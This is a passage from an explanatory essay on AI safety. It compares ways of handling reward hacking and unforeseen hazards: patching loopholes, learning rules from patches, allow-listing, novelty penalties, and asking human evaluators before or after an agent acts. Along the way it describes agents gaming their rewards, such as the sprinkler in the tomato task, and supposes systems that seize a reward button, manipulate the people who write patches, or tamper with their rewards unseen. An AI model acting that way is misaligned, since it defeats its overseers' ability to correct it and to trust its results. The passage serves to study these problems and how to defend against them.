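Broader patches can slow this down. Suppose each month's three hazards are an open shaft, a wet floor, and something new. If the designers write patches against shafts and wet floors in general, the agent makes three harmful visits in the first month and one in each later month, or 14 in the first year. The monthly number falls to zero only if new kinds of hazard stop appearing.

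New options can also appear because the system becomes more capable, as in the happiness example. If the designers fit the warehouse robot with an arm, it can open doors, turn valves and lift drums even in the same building, and a cost function that was complete for driving is no longer complete.

Rule changes like those in the Traveller tournament break a different condition, since each patch may add hazards of its own. If each patch removes one loophole, the total grows when patches create more than one new loophole on average, and patching can eventually catch up when they create fewer. Lenat said the tournament's rule changes added more loopholes than they removed, but he was describing one set of changes to one game.

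### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, proposed that an AI system should work out what its patches have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and breaks a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the designers add a patch each time. A better robot would infer from the first few patches that it should not break vases. Armstrong hoped that a varied enough set of patches would let an AI system infer prohibitions very different from the ones it was given.

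Some inference is unavoidable. Even the patch against breaking white vases has to apply in every room and every kind of light, and nobody will list all those conditions.

People may also write broader patches than this example assumes. A designer who sees one broken vase would probably forbid breaking anything on a shelf. This makes the problem less severe but moves it to the edge of the broader category, as happened with the rule against forcibly drugging people.

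A more hopeful argument is that learning systems tend to prefer simple rules, and "do not break vases" is simpler than "do not break white vases". But the simplest rule is not always the intended one. If a person presses a button to reward an AI system, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button, and a system that learns this has a reason to seize it. Armstrong himself asked whether a system that learns from patches might instead learn to manipulate the people who write them.

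The Arbital article is pessimistic about learning from examples. People find the instruction "do X, but not in a weird, worthless way" simple because a word like "poisonous" summarizes a lot of information for them. At the level of molecules, the boundary between poisonous and harmless substances is extremely complicated, and a few labelled examples are unlikely to pin it down. Armstrong went on to work on what he calls concept extrapolation, which he discusses in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022). It aims to extend a concept sensibly to new conditions, as physicists did when they kept a concept of mass after adopting special relativity.

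Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a practical method of this general kind. A designer writes an imperfect reward function, and a neural network learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, and adjusts the correction to fit the preferences. If reward and cost are in the same units, the ideal correction in a blind spot would deduct the gap g.

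The preferences alone do not determine how to correct the written reward. Suppose the written reward gives the trained policy's run 12 points and the reference run 8, but the evaluator prefers the reference run. The correction could raise the 8 or lower the 12. The method favours lowering the 12, because reward functions often err by giving bad behaviour too much reward. Where the written reward already ranks two runs correctly, the method is designed to leave it unchanged.

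Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks: pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. In the tomato task, visiting a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the written reward encourages the agent to go there and neglect the plants. By the end of training, the repaired rewards produced policies that matched or beat every competing method's on all four tasks. These policies also beat the reference policies. However, the correction eventually failed on the insulin task, where much longer training on the repaired reward made the results worse.

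They also prove that if the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy by the true reward. The proof assumes error-free preferences of a particular kind and comparisons between every pair of runs that the two policies might produce. It does not show that the policy will stop changing, or that the final policy will be the best possible. In the experiments, a program that used the true reward supplied the preferences. A human evaluator who did not recognise a leaking drum as dangerous could not supply the corrective preference.

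The method also learns from completed runs, so, as with Armstrong's vases, a policy has to enter the blind spot before anyone can object. In the ten-zone warehouse, if all three hazards are open shafts, a robot that infers "avoid drops" from the first patch makes one harmful visit instead of three. If the hazards are a shaft, a solvent store and an unstable rack, the robot can learn little about the other two from the first patch. It might instead infer "avoid new places", which fits all three patches, and never enter the seven harmless zones.

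Learning from patches seems better suited to reward maximisers than to curious agents. A learned rule is usually most reliable close to its examples. The nearest unblocked strategy is often close to a forbidden one, so a rule learned from past patches has a good chance of covering it. A curious agent's novelty bonus is highest far from anything the agent has encountered, where the rule has the least evidence behind it. Nobody seems to have tested this comparison directly, and Eurisko's second fleet shows that a reward maximiser can also move far from a forbidden strategy.

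### Permitting instead of forbidding

The Arbital article suggests that designers allow only the categories they have approved, rather than everything outside a list of forbidden categories. Options that nobody has considered would then be off limits.

Physical security usually works this way. In *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, Schneier points out that a lock admits anyone with the key, and that it is much easier to list the people who may enter an office than all the people who may not. Lists of forbidden people suit places that admit almost everyone, such as casinos. A robot that needs only five aisles resembles the office, while one built to explore a whole building is more like the casino.

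Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes how a system might learn an approved category from examples. Suppose a person approves the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, and rejects 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which also admits −1 and numbers of any size. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative still. The narrowest rule admits only the four approved numbers. The goal is a rule that is still fairly simple but admits as little as possible beyond the approved examples.

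Safer categories leave a curious agent less to explore. Under "odd numbers", it never runs out of new things to try. Odd numbers from 3 to 19 leave it five numbers that nobody has approved individually, the primes leave it three, and the narrowest rule leaves it none.

The same article extends the idea to plans. A conservative planner asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, as people normally do, rather than invent a new manufacturing process. If only an unusual step would work, the system can flag it for a person to check.

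Christiano (2016) objected that the proposal could mean two things. It might rely on the system to generalise the concept of a burrito correctly to new cases, and he saw little hope for that. Or it might rely on a procedure that people could run to decide whether something is a burrito. In that case, he thought an ordinary learner could already do well by making only things that would definitely pass, with no special work on conservative concepts. For the warehouse, the second version would require an inspection procedure that can identify a dangerous zone, and a carefully drawn category could not replace it.

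In the ten-zone warehouse, a robot that may enter only A does no harm but discovers nothing, so it would never find a better supply of packages in one of the seven harmless zones. If the designers inspect all ten zones first and recognise all three hazards, the robot can make its 42 harmless visits and no harmful ones. If they miss one hazard and approve that zone, the robot visits it six times, or once if somebody notices the first harm. A warehouse that opens ten zones a month needs ten inspections a month, even if the robot would have found nothing useful there.

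Some methods apply a softer version of this restriction by keeping an agent's policy close to behaviour that designers already trust. Experiments show a similar drawback. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that such methods often could not both avoid exploiting the reward and learn the best policy on its test tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that their repaired rewards outperformed a method that kept the policy close to the reference policy.

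An approved category can also contain hazards. Arbital warns that a system under strong pressure to optimise may find a dangerous example inside a category that looked narrow enough. A novelty bonus adds to this pressure because it is largest for the least typical members. Suppose the designers show the robot 50 ordinary aisles and approve "aisles". The aisle with the highest bonus might be a disused one where someone has stored damaged batteries. It still counts as an aisle, and the robot goes there first because it is the least like the 50 examples.

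## Using novelty as a warning instead of a reward

The less an aisle resembles the 50 that the designers approved, the weaker the evidence that it is safe. The designers could therefore reverse the sign of the novelty signal, so that the robot deducts more from a place's score when the place is less familiar. This deduction is called a caution penalty. It would lower the disused aisle's score even if nobody had thought of damaged batteries, but it would also lower the score of a harmless aisle that looked equally unfamiliar by the same amount.

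### Turning the bonus into a penalty

Penalizing novelty suits offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself. If it overrates an action missing from the recordings, it cannot discover the error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) subtracted an exploration bonus from the reward instead of adding it, which kept the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. The resulting agent was competitive with the best methods of the time on simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

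*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* sets the two uses side by side. Let b(s,a) be the novelty of an action, Q(s,a) its estimated long-run value, and s′ and a′ the next state and action. An agent that explores trains its estimates towards

r + λ · b(s,a) + γ · max Q(s′,a′),

while an offline agent trains them towards

r + γ · average of [Q(s′,a′) − λ · b(s′,a′)].

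The novelty term has changed sign, and it also applies to a different action. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, explain that recorded actions have almost no novelty because the predictor trained on them, so subtracting it from their rewards would change very little. The overestimates arise when the agent considers a next action that was not recorded. Suppose a recorded action has an estimated value of 6 and a novelty of 0.1, while an unrecorded one has an inflated value of 10 and a novelty of 5. With λ = 1, subtracting novelty gives scores of 5.9 and 5, so the agent chooses the recorded action.

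### Choosing among finished answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply a caution penalty to language models. They study best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system outputs the answer with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct, but also that at least one is wrong in a way the reward model overrates. In their tests, accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

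Their penalty uses the two networks of random network distillation, but the target is no longer random. It is the first ten layers of the reward model, frozen, which turn a question x and an answer y into a vector of internal features, T(x,y). A second network, P, learns to predict these features from up to 5,000 answers that the language model itself wrote to training questions. Nobody has to mark those answers right or wrong. The unfamiliarity of a new answer is

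α(x,y) = ‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖²,

and the system picks the answer with the highest

r̂(x,y) − λ · α(x,y),

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ is now the weight on unfamiliarity. For example, with λ = 0.8, an answer with a score of 2 and an unfamiliarity of 3 ends up at −0.4, below a plainer answer with a score of 1 and an unfamiliarity of 0.5, which ends up at 0.6. Training stops before the system is used, so the penalty does not fade with repetition as a novelty bonus does.

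Yu and colleagues tested this with a small language model on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512.

| Basis for choosing the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
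| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3 per cent at a smaller N, so the penalty more than reversed the decline. On the other two sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model giving misleading scores on problems much harder than those it was trained on. A designer would need a larger λ on such problems, but may not know in advance where the reward model is failing.

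Some of the gain probably comes from formatting. The instructions asked for the final answer on a marked line. In one example, the answer the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was a long worked solution that reached the wrong number and left out this line. The penalty moved it down to 996th. On another question, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some don't follow the format, and that the penalty filters those out.

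In a separate comparison on GSM8K, the choice of target strongly affected accuracy. The penalty's weight ran from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone). At a weight of 0.8, using the reward model's features as the target gave 81.0 per cent at N = 512. A randomly initialised target gave 74.9 per cent at best, and using no penalty gave 71.2 per cent. Predictors that copied the target's structure had about half the training error of simpler ones, but their final accuracy was lower, at 78.4 to 80.2 per cent compared with 81.3 to 82.2 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that the closer copies also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers, which removed the warning. Burda and colleagues did not see this failure in their test on handwritten digits, but it seems to occur to some degree here.

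Yu and colleagues also prove that a penalty of this kind can beat ordinary best-of-N selection in a simplified model. Each answer is a vector drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and both the true reward and the reward model's score are weighted sums of its entries. The two agree in the directions covered by the predictor's training data, and the true reward does not depend on any other direction. The expected advantage over best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √log N, and the penalised choice gets closer, in relative terms, to the best answer available. The proof uses random target networks, the version that did poorly in the experiments.

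The theorem assumes that unfamiliar features have no effect on the true reward, so the only possible error is to give credit for one. This also limits what the theorem implies for safety, because an unlisted hazard is an unfamiliar feature that does matter. A penalty might still steer a system away from the hazard, but the theorem does not cover that case.

The experiments involve no safety cost and no exploration. The penalty applies only after the language model has written all 512 answers, and writing a bad one does no harm. The nearest equivalent in the warehouse is a robot that plans 512 routes and then picks one to drive. The results are good evidence that unfamiliarity can indicate where a learned score is unreliable, but they do not test an agent that has to enter unfamiliar places to learn about them.

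### A bonus and a penalty in the same score

Designers who want both exploration and caution might combine a novelty bonus and a novelty penalty. If the bonus is η · b and the penalty is λ · b, where b is the same measure of novelty, the robot receives (η − λ) · b. This is a smaller bonus, or a penalty if λ is larger than η, and it treats the harmless zone D the same as the hazardous zone C.

The four-zone warehouse shows how much exploration is lost. Suppose the designers add a margin of κ/√m to the specified cost of each zone, where m is the number of times somebody has judged whether the zone is safe and κ sets the size of the margin. For a zone that nobody has judged, take m = 1, because the formula is undefined at zero. The cost still has a weight of 5, so

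score = task reward − 5 · (specified cost + κ/√m) + 1/√n.

If every visit also produces one safety judgement, then m = n, and the bonus and the margin combine into

(1 − 5κ)/√n.

At κ = 0.1, half the bonus remains. A scores 0.35 and both C and D start at 0.5, so the robot visits each twice instead of six times. This reduces harmful and harmless visits at the same rate. At κ = 0.2, the two terms cancel. A scores 0.3, C and D score 0, and the robot explores nothing new. Above 0.2, unfamiliar zones score below zero, and the robot would avoid them even if A offered no packages.

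The result is different if the two counts are separate. Suppose κ is still 0.2, and people have inspected D and judged it safe 100 times, but the robot has hardly been there.

| Zone | n | m | Task reward | Charge for specified cost | Bonus, 1/√n | Margin, 1/√m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
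| D | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The robot now goes to D. If A's score stays at 0.3, the robot visits D six times before returning to A, the same number as with no penalty, and it never enters C. Three inspections, rather than 100, would be enough for a first visit, because they would raise D's starting score to about 0.42.

Caution therefore has to depend on safety judgements rather than visits. If the designers counted visits, every uneventful trip through C would shrink the margin there. After 100 trips it would be down to 0.1, even if the robot had been spreading a slow leak the whole time and nobody had checked. In *ExTra*, which deals with training language models, an answer must similarly pass a check before its novelty counts. Somebody has to do the checking in the warehouse, and novelty can help decide what they check first.

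### Asking about behaviour before it happens

Reddy and colleagues' method, in which people judge imagined runs, is called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). The program starts with an imagined run and adjusts it step by step to increase some quantity, such as its novelty or the disagreement among several reward models. A person labels the result, the reward models train on the labels, and the cycle repeats. The agent acts in the real environment only once the person is satisfied.

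Novelty here determines which questions people answer, and the agent gets no reward for it. In the warehouse, people would answer questions about zones C and D first. If the designers recognised the lift shaft in C and added a penalty for it, the robot would explore D and do no harm.

In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) describe runs generated in a car-racing game with a fully trained reward model. The car left the road as quickly as possible in the runs with the lowest predicted reward and stood still in the most novel ones. Novelty alone can evidently produce questions about odd but harmless behaviour, and runs with low predicted reward may provide more information about danger. Leike and Reddy found that the usefulness of each kind of run depended on the task and on how much data they had collected.

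Those experiments used simulated users, but *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with people. The agent saw a simulated arena through a camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours steering it safely, which produced 15,000 recordings for the model of the environment. One contractor then spent ten hours drawing 700 curves over short imagined clips to show how good or bad each moment was.

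ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard agent that learned by trial and error, and all of its falls were steering mistakes by the contractors. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. It did learn to collect all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained an accident, retrained the model of the environment and collected new curves. The agent was about as safe as before. People can therefore teach an agent to avoid a kind of accident that is missing from its data, at least when they can see the danger coming. This study supports asking before acting, but it did not test novelty as a way to choose questions. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 came from runs with very high or very low predicted reward.

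### Asking about behaviour afterwards

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* uses novelty to choose which runs an evaluator judges. Its method groups similar states together and counts a state as new if no run judged so far contains a state from the same group. After each round of training, the evaluator sees every run with at least a set number of new states. The evaluator splits each run into segments and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. A network learns a cost function from these labels, and the agent trains on that cost. As the agent settles into familiar behaviour, fewer runs contain enough new states, so the evaluator judges fewer runs without a preset schedule.

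The experiments compared the novelty rule with choosing runs at random and with choosing those whose safety the network was least sure of. The novelty rule gave the best results, using about 1,950 questions, while the alternatives had a budget of 2,000. The network was also less accurate on novel runs than on familiar ones. This supports the premise that a learned cost function is least reliable in unfamiliar places, though the paper didn't separate costs that were too low from costs that were too high.

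On a task where the agent had to circle a point without crossing two boundaries, it broke the rule on 1.9 per cent of steps. The best run of an agent that knew the true cost broke it on 0.4 per cent. Two other methods that learned from feedback reached 11.4 and 35.2 per cent, even though they received feedback on every run. In a harder task with obstacles and a cost limit of 40, the agent's cost averaged 35.1, and it earned nearly as much reward as the agent that knew the true cost. When the same task used a simulated car, both agents went slightly over the limit.

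The evaluator had to judge between about 650 and 7,900 runs, depending on the task. On the simplest tasks, the evaluator gave each run one mark, so 650 runs needed 650 marks. In the obstacle tasks, dangerous contacts were so brief that the evaluator had to mark every step separately. At 1,000 steps per run, 7,900 runs needed about 7.9 million marks. A script with access to the true cost supplied the marks, which no team of people could do at that scale.

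The evaluator also judges each run after it ends, so in the warehouse the question about the lift shaft would come after the robot had been wrecked. ReQueST avoids this problem, but it relies on a model of places the robot has not been.

### Hazards that people and predictors miss

Both methods assume that the evaluator can recognise danger. If inspectors catch each of the three hazards in the ten-zone warehouse with probability 0.9 before the robot explores, and the robot makes six visits to each hazard they miss, the expected number of harmful visits falls from 18 to 3 · 0.1 · 6 = 1.8.

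More inspections do not necessarily help. If 100 inspectors, like the mentor described earlier, do not know that a cleaning fluid is toxic, they can all approve the store where it leaks. The margin there shrinks to a tenth of its starting size, as if the approvals were 100 independent pieces of evidence.

Imagined runs add another way to miss a hazard, because people can judge only what the model shows them. If no recording comes near the lift shaft, the model may show ordinary floor there, and the people who label the run will approve it. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends to some extent on states that are nearly unsafe, such as standing close to a visible edge. They contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation becomes unsafe almost as soon as the gripper opens. They also expect that future AI systems may tamper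 with their own rewards in ways that people cannot recognise.

A warning also fails if the measure of novelty does not rise. A road with an ambulance on it looks familiar to a car that cannot perceive ambulances. Even when the agent perceives unfamiliar actions, researchers have disagreed about how well random network distillation detects them. Rezaeifar and colleagues found that it could not separate recorded actions from altered ones well enough. When Nikulin and colleagues repeated the experiment, the method separated them about as well as a group of 25 value networks. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than its target, and they could not confirm that this explained the earlier result. In their own tasks, they avoided making the predictor larger than the target, because a larger predictor sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar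 actions too.

Detecting novelty was also not enough for their agent to perform well. With the usual design, training could not find actions with a low penalty, so the agent scored poorly. Changing how the target network combined the state with the action solved this.

Familiar mistakes are a separate problem. The predictor Yu and colleagues used learned from the language model's own answers, including the wrong ones. A mistake the language model makes often will therefore look typical and receive little penalty, as with the robot that wears away a painted line in an aisle it uses every day.

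Caution can also prevent the discoveries that exploration is meant to produce, as it did for the risk-averse planner in Lavaland. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* describes how this loss can become permanent. If the agent underestimates the cost of a region, it goes there, and the estimate improves when the evaluator objects. But if it overestimates the cost, it stays away and never produces the run that would correct the estimate. Agents became overly cautious when the experimenters kept only the most recent feedback, and the paper suggests that this loop is part of the reason.
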